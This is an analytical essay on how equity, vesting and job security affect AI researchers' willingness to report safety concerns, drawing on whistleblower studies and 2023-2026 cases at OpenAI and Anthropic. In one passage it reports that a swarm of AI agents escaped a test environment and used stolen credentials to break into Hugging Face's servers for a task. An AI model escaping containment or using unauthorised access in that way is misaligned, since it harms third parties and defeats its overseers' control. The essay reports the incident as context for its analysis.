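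But a rising share price increases what people own and what they could lose in the same proportion. A researcher with $24 million vested and $24 million unvested would lose half her wealth if the company dismissed her. If the price triples again, she has $72 million of each and would still lose half. On the same assumption about satisfaction, she is no braver than before. She becomes braver as her shares vest and she sells them, provided that the company doesn't keep giving her new ones. The fraction of her wealth that a researcher would keep after dismissal is therefore more useful for testing the second view than her total wealth.

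Plans to give the money away complicate this further. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, according to Fore. A person who wants only a comfortable life has little use for a second $100 million, but a person who plans to give it to charity may think the second will do nearly as much good as the first. She could stay silent for unselfish reasons, and find that easier to justify to herself than staying silent out of greed.

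Companies seem unsure what their own employees would do. Fore (2026) reports in *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would react if its stock fell to zero. Candidates can easily guess the right answer, so their replies probably reveal little. Besides any money, a rich researcher who was dismissed would lose computing power, colleagues and influence over how the company builds AI. She could regain some of these at another frontier company, but a charity or university could hardly offer the same computing power.

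### Whether she speaks inside or in public

Suppose the researcher in the second case, with no rival to help her, considers raising the flaw at an internal meeting. Investors won't learn of it, so F is zero. She puts the chance of dismissal at 5 percent and the chance of getting the flaw fixed at 15 percent. The expected good is now $1.5 million and the expected cost $1.2 million, so she speaks. Both views are then partly right about her, because she tells her managers about the flaw but doesn't disclose it publicly.

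This would often be a good outcome, because managers can fix a flaw faster than a regulator can. But if they decide not to fix it, nobody outside can check their judgment. In October 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers for what it called a "breach of trust". It defended the decision after the three accused it of putting corporate interests over safety, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concludes that people outside the labs currently hear of such incidents only if the labs choose to reveal them.

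Most of the influence Curi describes came from researchers who gave opinions on political donations and regulation. A researcher can publish such opinions without revealing anything confidential. These cases support the claim that companies tolerate argument from people they need, but they provide little evidence about what happens to someone who discloses a failed safety test. Curi herself treats the three dismissals as a sign of how much dissent OpenAI will accept.

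*Right to Warn* proposed anonymity as a way to reduce the risk. It accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process if one existed, but called for them to be free to go to the public if there was none or if it had failed. Anonymity would lower q, but it works badly when few people know about a danger. If only five people saw a test result, their manager has only five people to suspect, so a company that restricts information to prevent poaching also makes anonymous reports easier to trace. An anonymous critic also can't threaten to leave, because managers don't know whom they would lose. A critic should therefore want anonymity if she believes the first view, but not if she believes the second.

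### Whether leaving replaces objecting

Hirschman also warned that easy exit can weaken an organisation, because the people who care most about quality tend to leave first, and they would have complained most effectively. One of his examples was the Nigerian railways, which stayed bad despite competition from trucks, in part because the customers who might have fought for better service switched to trucks. Similarly, if the parents who care most about education move their children to private schools, the public schools lose their best critics.

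The same could happen at an AI company with 200 researchers, 20 of whom worry enough about safety to object. If 12 of those 20 leave in a year without explaining why, the company loses 6 percent of its researchers but 60 percent of its likely critics. Managers may not notice, because 6 percent is ordinary turnover. SignalFire's figures suggest that even Anthropic and DeepMind lose around a tenth of their new hires each year.

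The problem is even harder to see when researchers move in both directions. Hirschman described dissatisfied customers who switch back and forth between equally bad suppliers. Each supplier gains customers as fast as it loses them, so it never learns that anything is wrong. Similarly, if worried researchers at two AI companies each assume the other company is safer, they may trade places, and neither company will have a reason to improve. A bidding war makes this more likely because both companies will readily pay to hire each other's researchers.

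Unvested equity works against this by keeping critics inside the company. In his later essay, Hirschman conceded that he had too readily assumed that leaving is easy, and that when it is hard, speaking up becomes relatively more attractive. The researcher with no rival offer would certainly lose $24 million by resigning but would run only a small risk of losing it by objecting internally, so she has good reason to try that first. Once a rival offers to replace all her equity, she can leave without losing money and avoid the argument. Great wealth could have a similar effect even without a rival offer, because a rich researcher can afford to retire. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, Palazzolo raised the possibility of mass departures on the day the company listed its shares.

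Researchers can also voice concerns by resigning. When Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who had stayed endorsed his concerns, as Curi reports. Colleagues can't endorse concerns that a departing researcher never shares, and a non-disparagement clause may give her a reason not to share them.

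## What studies of whistleblowers show about pay and job security

Nobody has measured whether a large equity grant makes an AI researcher less likely to report a danger. Economists and accounting researchers have asked similar questions about employees who came across accounting fraud, false bills to the government, unsafe workplaces and sexual harassment, mostly in the United States. Their work on stock options addresses one part of the decision rule described earlier, the value an employee's own shares might lose if she speaks up. Their work on job security addresses another part, what she would lose if she were fired, and the evidence there is better.

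### Stock options at companies that misreported their accounts

*Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting* (Call, Kedia and Rajgopal, 2016) provides the best-known evidence that equity keeps employees quiet. Misreporting usually inflates a company's share price, so employees with stock options gain while it stays hidden. The sample covered 784 shareholder lawsuits against 663 companies between 1996 and 2011. The researchers looked at the options each company granted to rank-and-file employees (those below the executives).

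| Companies | Options granted to ordinary employees, as a share of all the company's stock |
|---|---|
| Misreporting companies, until discovery | 2.49% |
| Control companies | 1.62% |
| Misreporting companies with no employee whistleblower | 2.44% |
| Misreporting companies with an employee whistleblower | 1.37% |

(The last two figures cover only the period of the violation, which may be why the first figure is higher than both.)

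Companies that avoided a whistleblower had granted 78 percent more options than companies that had one. Companies also granted more options while misreporting than in other years. The size of the increase depends on the comparison. The first two rows differ by 54 percent, while Fortune (2017) reported that companies issued 14 percent more options when they were allegedly misreporting. Call and colleagues concluded that companies discourage whistleblowing by giving employees a reason to stay quiet.

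In a reply in the same journal issue, Sloan (2016) called the evidence "largely circumstantial" and puzzling in several respects, and said further research would have to rule out other explanations. Two are easy to imagine. A struggling company might falsify its accounts and also pay staff in options because it can't afford raises. A company with overpriced shares might find options a cheap way to pay people. Either would explain the first two rows of the table even if no company was trying to buy silence.

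This is a serious objection to the claim about managers' motives. It is a weaker objection to the claim that matters for AI, which is that equity keeps employees quiet whatever the company's reason for granting it. That claim rests on the last two rows, and a cash shortage doesn't obviously explain why whistleblowers appeared at the companies that granted fewer options. But the companies may have differed in other ways. For example, those that pay heavily in options may attract optimists who are slower to suspect fraud.

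The sums also look too small to persuade many people to knowingly hide a fraud. Suppose a company is worth $5 billion and has 10,000 employees. The difference between 1.37 and 2.44 percent of its stock is $53.5 million, or $5,350 worth of shares per employee, and options on those shares would be worth less. The handful of employees who knew about the fraud may have received far more than the average, but company-wide figures can't show this.

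Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, tested whether employees who own options guard the company's value, as investors are supposed to. They found no support for this, even at companies where the average employee held more than $6,699 in options. Their test wasn't designed to detect whether options silence employees, but it does count against the idea that employees with a stake in a company will police it.

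### What people say they would do

Experiments avoid the problem of comparing unlike companies because the researcher decides who holds which kind of stock. Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers' Decisions*, compared unrestricted stock with restricted stock, which the holder can't sell until some condition is met. Managers with unrestricted stock were less inclined to report wrongdoing, according to a summary in Scheetz, Wall and Wilson's *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions*. *Restricted Stock is on the Rise* adds that restricted stock may encourage reporting when whistleblowers are also offered a large reward.

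This counts against the view that unvested equity silences people, since unvested equity is also restricted. Someone who can't sell shares for years may want a fraud stopped before it grows, while someone who can sell today would lose money if bad news came out before they sold.

Scheetz and colleagues ran an experiment in which 211 participants considered a fraud at a company where they held stock options. The options would vest either soon or much later, and were either worth exercising at the current share price or not. When vesting was near, participants were more willing to report the fraud if their options were worth exercising. When vesting was far off, willingness was highest among those whose options were not worth exercising.

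The researchers suggest that people with valuable options about to vest want to stop the damage at once. They also found that half of the employees who held options would, on discovering fraud, sell their stock if they could, which is illegal insider trading. Some of the people who seemed courageous may therefore have planned to sell first.

The implications for an AI researcher whose shares vest monthly are unclear. She belongs in both groups, because part of her equity is always about to vest and much of the rest is years away. Before her company goes public, she may also be unable to sell any shares. The paper is a draft under substantial revision, and its participants risked neither a job nor a fortune by saying they would report. Together, the experiments show that the terms of a grant can matter as much as its size, but they don't establish that more equity means less reporting.

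### What happens to employees who report

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to identify who exposed each one. Someone other than the company's management or board exposed 152 of them. Employees exposed 17 percent of those 152, more than any other group, while the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, exposed 7 percent. Employees exposed more frauds because they come across evidence in their ordinary work, while outsiders have to look for it.

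Dyck and colleagues found that 82 percent of the employees who were publicly named after exposing fraud said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed as a result. A lawyer for James Bingham, who exposed fraud at Xerox, said "he'll never get a job in Corporate America again". Many other employees stayed anonymous, though the paper gives their share as 45 percent in one place and 37 percent in another.

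The often-cited 82 percent figure describes only 17 people, as Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*. They studied more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act, which lets private citizens sue companies for defrauding the American government and keep part of the money it recovers. Retaliation was common in these cases too, with companies firing the whistleblower in more than a third and leaving her unpunished in only 21 percent.

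The long-run damage was smaller than Bingham's lawyer would have predicted. Up to ten years after they filed, whistleblowers earned 7.3 to 8.6 percent less per year than similar colleagues. Of 89 whose careers the researchers could trace on a networking site, 52 percent found a job at least as good as their old one, usually within about a year. Another 21 percent became self-employed, and 35 percent changed industry.

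Both results probably overstate how well whistleblowers do afterwards. The researchers estimated income from the median for each person's neighbourhood, so someone who took a large pay cut but kept her house would seem to have lost nothing. People with a public career profile have also probably done better than those without one. Even so, the larger study makes it hard to argue that reporting usually ends a career. The financial losses fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, which mildly supports the view that senior people can afford to speak.

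Dyck and colleagues found that half of the 20 stock analysts who exposed a fraud held "all-star" status in an annual investor poll, compared with 9.8 percent of the 397 other analysts who covered the same companies. The whistleblowers were also more likely to work at a leading bank (60 percent against 38 percent), and those who were already stars seemed less likely than other stars to lose that status within two years. Dyck and colleagues infer that successful analysts speak up because they don't fear retaliation from the companies they cover.

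This is the most direct support in the literature for the view that scarcity protects dissent, but an analyst works for a bank, not for the company whose fraud she exposes, and her employer may even be pleased. The nearest equivalent in AI is a famous researcher at one company who criticises another, which takes less courage than criticising her own. Stars may also have had better information, or journalists may have listened only to stars. Twenty people are too few to separate these explanations.

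### Whether a cheaper dismissal makes people speak

Researchers can't learn how many people kept quiet by studying those who spoke up. To find that out, they need something unrelated to the wrongdoing that changes how much losing a job would hurt.

Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) studied large increases in American unemployment benefits and found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator when benefits rose. Penalties and recorded violations also rose, which suggests that many of the extra complaints were sound. The effect was concentrated at companies with signs that retaliation was more likely, such as poor employee relations and weak internal controls. If benefits had encouraged complaints for a reason unrelated to retaliation, the effect would probably have been spread more evenly. This pattern is the best evidence that fear of dismissal, and not just indifference,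 keeps people from reporting.

Dahl and Knepper (2021), in *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, come closest to testing whether the ease of finding another job affects reporting. They examined how selective victims were in filing harassment charges with the responsible federal agency. If victims come forward only with stronger cases, more of the weaker but genuine ones probably go unreported. Selectivity rose with unemployment, and it rose by more than 30 percent after North Carolina halved its unemployment insurance program following the Great Recession. People with worse outside options seem to put up with more before they complain. Dahl and Knepper had to infer unreported harassment from the charges that people did file, so their estimate depends on that inference being right.

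No published study appears to link non-competes to whistleblowing. If a non-compete makes a new job harder to get, Dahl and Knepper's result suggests that it should make employees less likely to speak up. DeepMind's researchers should then be more cautious than their counterparts in California, but nobody has checked this.

Laws against retaliation have a weaker record than one might expect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave American employees who report corporate fraud more protection against being fired. Dyck and colleagues found that employees' share of exposed frauds then fell from 18 to 13 percent. Much of this drop reflects a rise in auditors' share from 6 to 24 percent, which reduced everyone else's. But even excluding the auditors' cases, employees' share still fell slightly, from about 19 to 17 percent.

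Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2022) found that laws against retaliatory firing made workplaces safer only where employers faced strong enough penalties for breaking them. *Whistleblower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2018) describes a laboratory experiment in which protection led to more reports of misbehaviour, but also to unfounded ones, which gave the participants playing prosecutors less reason to investigate.

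Money has a clearer effect. Whistleblowers under the False Claims Act can collect 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers, and rewards in the study by Dyck and colleagues ran as high as $70 million. Employees exposed 41 percent of frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, and 14 percent elsewhere. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, but Dey and colleagues found a similar effect in a cleaner comparison. After three appeals-court rulings made whistleblower lawsuits under the Act more rewarding in some parts of the country, courts there received 6.9 percent more of them. Employees were no less likely to report the problem internally first.

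### How much of this applies to AI researchers

The people in these studies mostly had ordinary salaries. A whistleblower under the False Claims Act can expect about $140,000, which is nearly three years' pay for a typical American employee but trivial to a researcher with $24 million in unvested shares. The sizes of the effects therefore can't be applied to her. Their direction probably still holds, because a rival's promise to replace her equity would reduce the money she would lose if fired, as unemployment benefits do, but by a far larger amount.

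Unlike a rival's offer, though, unemployment benefits don't depend on whether other employers like whistleblowers. Dahl and Knepper's finding about unemployment rates is a better guide here, but it concerns the general supply of jobs, so it is weak evidence about six companies that may all distrust the same person.

The findings apply much better to less sought-after staff, and the evidence on job security applies to them almost unchanged. A junior tester or contractor may be the first to see a bad result, but she has little wealth to fall back on and no rival company trying to hire her. A bidding war for a few star researchers does nothing to protect such workers.

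Unemployment benefits can't make up for a fall in the value of an employee's shares in the company. In the cases that Dyck and colleagues studied, share prices fell by about 20 percent on average in the two days around the exposure of a fraud. The earlier example of a researcher deciding whether to speak assumed a fall of 2 percent. With a fall of 20 percent, she would lose $4.8 million on her vested shares, more than twice what she thought speaking was worth, and would stay silent even if a rival company made up all her other losses. Exposing a safety flaw might not lower the price nearly as much, since it doesn't show that past profits were false, but nobody knows how far an AI company's shares would typically fall.

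Another difference is that fraud is illegal, while many dangerous decisions about AI are not. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that whistleblowing might suit AI because secrecy blocks other routes to disclosure, but one of its main examples of legal protection, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, covers evidence of corporate fraud. Rewards under the False Claims Act come from money the government recovers, so a whistleblower gets no reward if the company has broken no law. The findings on rewards and legal protection therefore don't apply to lawful but dangerous conduct unless legislators extend the law to cover it.

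Heese and Leonelli (2025) note in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing* that employees often hesitate to blow the whistle because they aren't sure a regulator will investigate. An AI researcher may be quite sure that no regulator can investigate her concern, so she would expect speaking up to do less good, however rich or employable she is.

The harm an AI researcher fears also lies in the future. Dyck and colleagues left out lawsuits that judges dismissed or that companies settled for less than $3 million, so their whistleblowers' accusations had held up. A researcher who warns that a model might one day help someone build a weapon may never be proved right, and almost certainly won't be if the company listens to her. The workplace complaints that Heese and Pérez-Cavazos studied are the closest parallel, because people complain about an unguarded machine before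 it injures anyone. But an inspector can check the machine against a rule. With AI, well-founded and unfounded warnings may be hard to tell apart for years, which makes the problem that Mechtenberg and colleagues found in the laboratory more worrying.

Some researchers will speak up despite the risks to their pay and job security. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) reports that whistleblowers appeared to have at least partly moral motives in 87 percent or more of its cases, and that only 13 percent sought anonymity. Because the study covers only people who spoke up, it can't show how many others had the same motives and stayed silent. Still, the figures suggest that the decision isn't purely financial, especially for people who joined an AI company because they worried about the technology.

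The finding about access is the most likely to apply to AI companies, since unreleased models are at least as well hidden from outsiders as company accounts are. Because outsiders can't see the models, a researcher often needs colleagues to confirm her story. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (2026) presents a mathematical model of wrongdoing in Britain's health service that outsiders can't easily verify. In the model, protecting the whistleblower's job doesn't affect whether her colleagues back her, because they weigh their own careers and how far they are implicated. If AI companies work the same way, a rival's offer to one star researcher would protect only her, and the colleagues who could confirm her account would still have their own jobs and shares to think about.

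## Researchers who spoke up at AI companies, 2023 to 2026

In November 2023 nearly everyone at OpenAI took a public stand together, but they were defending their chief executive, not reporting a danger.

### The threat to leave for Microsoft

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Microsoft promised jobs at the same pay to everyone who came. Altman returned as chief executive five days after his dismissal.

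The employees had money at stake as well as loyalty. Investors were about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the deal would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left. It went ahead after Altman returned.

This case shows more clearly than any other in AI how much power scarce employees can have. OpenAI's employees defied their board at little risk, because the company couldn't replace them and a rich company had offered to hire them all, so nobody had to fear standing alone. But they used this power against the directors who oversaw the company, and Fortune (2024) noted that three directors who focused on the safety of advanced AI lost their seats. Loyalty, pressure from colleagues and the share sale all gave employees reasons to act as they did, so nobody can say how much the money mattered.

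### OpenAI's exit agreements

Before May 2024, OpenAI gave people who resigned a document to sign that barred them for life from criticising the company and from revealing that they had agreed to this. If they refused, OpenAI could cancel equity that had already vested. The news site Vox exposed the terms that month.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, had resigned in April and refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million, which he said was about 85 percent of his family's wealth. The researcher in the earlier example, with $24 million vested and as much unvested, would have lost half her equity. Kokotajlo also wasn't joining a rival that might replace the money.

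After the press coverage, Altman wrote that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the clause should never have existed and that he was embarrassed by it. The company told former employees that it would not cancel their equity, and it released most of them from the ban on criticism. Kokotajlo kept his shares because of the publicity. The law had given him little protection, as Sayidali and colleagues point out.

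The reversal allows a rough test of the contract's effect, separate from that of pay. William Saunders, who had worked on controlling very advanced AI, left OpenAI in February 2024 and answered "no comment" when someone asked him why. In June, less than two weeks after the company released its former employees from the contract's restrictions, he and four other former employees signed the *Right to Warn* letter under their own names. They hadn't become richer or easier to employ in the meantime, but OpenAI had given up its power to take their shares.

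The timing suggests but does not prove that the threat to vested equity had kept some people quiet. The scandal had also made journalists eager to listen, and the letter let the former employees speak as a group. Two other former OpenAI employees still signed anonymously. The timing is much weaker evidence about the effect of large pay packages that carry no such threat.

OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's confidentiality terms were illegal. In August 2024 a US senator asked Altman for records of how OpenAI had changed its agreements and of employees' requests to make disclosures, according to Longterm Wiki, an online reference work.

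### What happened to the critics of 2024

Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever led OpenAI's "superalignment" team, which studied how to control AI far more capable than people. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a back seat to shiny products". Anthropic hired him within weeks, and later hired John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who also wanted to focus on safety, as Fortune (2024) reported.

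Leike's move to Anthropic is good evidence that a rival will hire a known critic. But Anthropic presents itself as the more careful company, so his criticism of OpenAI's safety culture suited it. He had also given an opinion about priorities rather than published confidential test results, so Anthropic had less reason to fear for its own secrets.

OpenAI fired two less prominent members of the same team, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, on suspicion of leaking in April 2024 after an internal investigation, according to a report relayed by Silicon UK. Aschenbrenner had sent directors a memo warning that the company's security was weak. But he later said OpenAI told him the memo was why it had fired him instead of giving him a warning. The main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers months earlier, though he said he had removed anything sensitive from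 it.

After both men were accused of leaking, Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm and Anthropic hired Izmailov. Their cases are evidence that such an accusation doesn't make a researcher unemployable, but both had rare skills in a booming industry, so their cases don't show what would happen to an ordinary employee.

About half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff left in the months before August 2024. Kokotajlo told Fortune he couldn't speak for all of them, but suspected many shared his belief that OpenAI was close to building human-level AI and not ready for the consequences. He also described a "chilling effect" on employees who tried to publish research about the risks. If he was right, many critics left without saying why, which is the loss Hirschman warned about. Some of them moved to Anthropic, so the industry did not lose their concerns and skills.

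### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face break-in

In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost no one can prove retaliation in such a case, and that the remaining employees will draw their own conclusions about speaking up.

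In February, researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI resigned within days of each other, the latter citing ethical concerns, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). In March, Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's hardware work, resigned over the company's dealings with the American military. In a post quoted by PC Gamer, she objected to surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight and to weapons that kill without human authorisation.

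Unlike Kalinowski, who objected to a policy that outsiders could also judge, two other OpenAI employees had noticed a problem that outsiders could not see. Months before July 2026, they warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. These details come from a New York Times report that members of Congress later cited, as described in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026).

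In July OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information they needed for a task.

The two employees took the safer course of objecting internally, but their warning didn't lead to the change they wanted. Accepting it would have delayed a release, and the company faced no consequences for ignoring it until the break-in. Any leverage the employees had wasn't enough to make the company accept the delay. The case also shows that a company can let employees speak freely without acting on what they say.

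### The "pacing the frontier" letter

After the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced systems so that safety work could catch up. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that Jasmine Wang of OpenAI had coined the word "pacing" for this idea, according to a letter she later wrote with two colleagues.

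The signatories asked for something that could reduce the value of their own shares. Signing was fairly safe, because no company could easily punish hundreds of scarce employees at once, and the letter expressed a policy view without revealing secrets. The signatories were probably a small minority, though. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees that November, so even if every signatory had worked there, they would have been only about a fifth of its staff.

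In 2023 more than 90 percent of OpenAI's staff signed the letter supporting Altman. The difference is what one would expect if equity influences which causes employees support, but there are other explanations. Bringing back a popular chief executive was a simple demand. Many AI researchers also sincerely believe that slowing down would hand the lead to less careful competitors. And the two letters circulated among different groups.

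### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of building a model), resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had worked before. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he argued the companies' safety work, which he didn't dismiss as fake, could not withstand the pressure to race. He also argued that researchers who saw the dangers carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped, and that private companies shouldn't be making such decisions alone.

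Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before his vesting cliff, so he received none of the equity he had been promised. The cliff would have come around the time Anthropic listed its shares. He also said he was leaving the industry altogether, which meant giving up the option of working at another AI company.

However, he still held equity in OpenAI. This could have made him braver, since Anthropic could not take that wealth away, or more cautious, since he was criticising a company whose shares he owned. The exit agreements of 2024 might have put that equity at risk, but OpenAI had since given up the power to cancel vested equity for criticism. That change may have made his decision easier, though he hasn't said so publicly.

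People who think unvested equity keeps researchers quiet can reasonably reply that Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. A colleague with three years of rising grants would have had much more to lose. His case shows that being two months from a vesting cliff doesn't stop everyone from speaking up, but not how many others are deterred.

Two Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him and kept their jobs. One was Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. He said that he thought Anthropic was doing what it could, but that it had no plan yet for aligning AI far more capable than people.

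Employees of most other companies could hardly say this about their product and keep their jobs. At Anthropic it was less of a break with the employer, because the company has long warned about the same danger. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that some sceptics regard such warnings as advertising for the power of AI, though Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt. Hubinger took a real risk by admitting that the company had no plan, but he did not reveal any failed tests or confidential methods.

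Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders agreed with him and promised a bill to pause AI development. In October Coxon testified before the New York City Council, where former insiders warned that current safety fixes might be "duct tape that will fall off later", according to Gioino's *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* (2026).

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both pledged to do so, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. On September 29, leading AI executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump, who had called the warnings a "hoax" earlier that month. But Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

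It is hard to know how much of this Coxon caused. The companies were disclosing new break-ins by their agents in the same weeks, and NPR reports that the Hugging Face attack contributed to his decision to resign. He probably made the public pay attention sooner, but the break-ins would have pressured the companies even if he had stayed.

The resignation also gives some indication of how much public warnings cost a company's shareholders. Anthropic completed its stock market listing two months after one researcher accused it of gambling with people's lives and another said it had no plan. These general warnings didn't prevent the sale, though the price might have been higher without them. Evidence of a specific failure that the company had hidden might have done more damage.

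### Influence over political spending and policy

The clearest reported successes of high-status researchers are the political ones Curi describes, such as Brockman's cancelled donation to a pro-AI group and OpenAI's support for state AI bills. Axios reported that the super PAC Leading the Future had raised more than $125 million by February from Brockman, the investment firm a16z and others.

Researchers also affected Anthropic's politics and complicated its attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon after a clash with the government earlier in the year. A source close to the administration told Curi that OpenAI's researchers had "neutered" the company in policy debates. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. The first source was complaining about an unpredictable negotiating partner and may have exaggerated the researchers' power, but such complaints would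 be odd if executives were ignoring their researchers.

These concessions may have been easy to make. Brockman saved $25 million by giving way, and backing a state transparency bill doesn't delay a model. The two employees who had warned about monitoring asked for something that would have slowed a release, and they didn't get it. OpenAI's later pause in training was certainly expensive, but by then it also faced break-ins, lawmakers and a rival that had promised to slow down. The cases fit the idea that a company gives way when losing the researchers who object would hurt it more, but there are too few cases to prove it.

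### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three people, whom The Wall Street Journal identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni were researchers who had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

All three had spoken publicly in the weeks before OpenAI fired them. Balesni wrote on September 10 that he thought AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill all humans. The next day, Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but "very happy" to be allowed to say so. Wang warned that racing towards AI that improves itself was dangerous. These posts appear in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

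The three gave different accounts of what OpenAI had told them:

- Korbak said that the company dismissed him for the way he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had asked METR to examine the attack, and Korbak was its technical contact. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He said that he received no details and nothing in writing.
- Balesni said that he heard on his exit call that he had been talking too much to outside safety organisations, with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property. He denied ever sharing any.
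- Wang said that the stated reason was her access to an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her this access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.

On October 8, fired members of OpenAI's safety team published a four-page letter to the company's safety leadership. They wrote that abrupt dismissals like theirs were making colleagues afraid to speak, and urged the company to keep its models easy to monitor and to honour its promise to admit outside evaluators. They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's Astra model to The Information (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*).

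OpenAI denied retaliating. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and told NPR that the three had broken its rules more than once, in ways that went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. In a memo to staff, a research leader "strongly" agreed with the letter's recommendations and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The company didn't publish the specific violations.

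More details emerged later in October. OpenAI had reportedly checked the three employees' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in chats with Ryan Greenblatt. He was then a researcher at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) reports that the company suspected the three of leaking model designs, and that police had earlier arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging an executive meeting room. A company in that position would have good reason to worry about leaks, whatever it thought of its critics.

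On October 29, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, sent Altman eleven sets of questions to answer by November 13. They asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups, and wanted Altman to promise not to fire employees who shared safety information. They complained that OpenAI had not mentioned the two employees' earlier warnings when it answered a previous letter from Casar in August.

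OpenAI's account gains some support from September, when the company tolerated harsh public criticism from all three. If it had wanted to punish them for their opinions, it could have done so then. Against that, OpenAI gave the three of them different reasons, reportedly did not document at least Korbak's, and dismissed two people who had just helped to investigate its most embarrassing failure. The use of disappearing messages doesn't settle the question, because both leakers and people who value privacy use them. The best evidence for either side may also have disappeared with those messages.

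Both accounts could be partly true. The three may have broken rules that OpenAI enforces less strictly against people who don't embarrass it. To check this, outsiders would need to know how the company treated similar breaches by other employees, and it hasn't published that information.

The researchers in this case had skills that AI companies compete to hire, but this didn't protect them from dismissal. Demand for their skills might still protect them from lasting financial harm if a rival replaces what they lost. A rival considering them would face a harder choice than Anthropic did with Leike, because OpenAI accuses them of mishandling information, not merely of disagreeing.

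### Changes to vesting and reporting policies

Competition for staff has improved some employment terms. OpenAI used to make new employees wait a year for their first equity to vest. It cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and dropped it that December. The Wall Street Journal reported that the company wanted new employees to take risks without fearing dismissal before their first shares vested.

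Removing the one-year vesting cliff helps new employees most. The invented researcher joins with $16 million in shares that vest over four years. After eleven months she would own nothing under a one-year cliff, but without one she owns about $3.7 million and has no special reason to keep quiet until her anniversary. She still has $12.3 million unvested, though. If the share price triples by the end of her second year, she has $24 million to lose, the same as she would with a cliff.

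OpenAI also published its internal policy for raising concerns in October 2024, and as of mid-2025 it was the only frontier company to have published such a policy in full. Publication lets employees and outsiders see what the company has promised, but it can't make executives accept a warning. The policy had been public for more than a year when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### What whistleblower law covers

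*Right to Warn* complained in 2024 that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal conduct. Legislators have since partly filled this gap.

| Law or bill | Who has protection, and for what | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or inside the company | In force since January 2026 |
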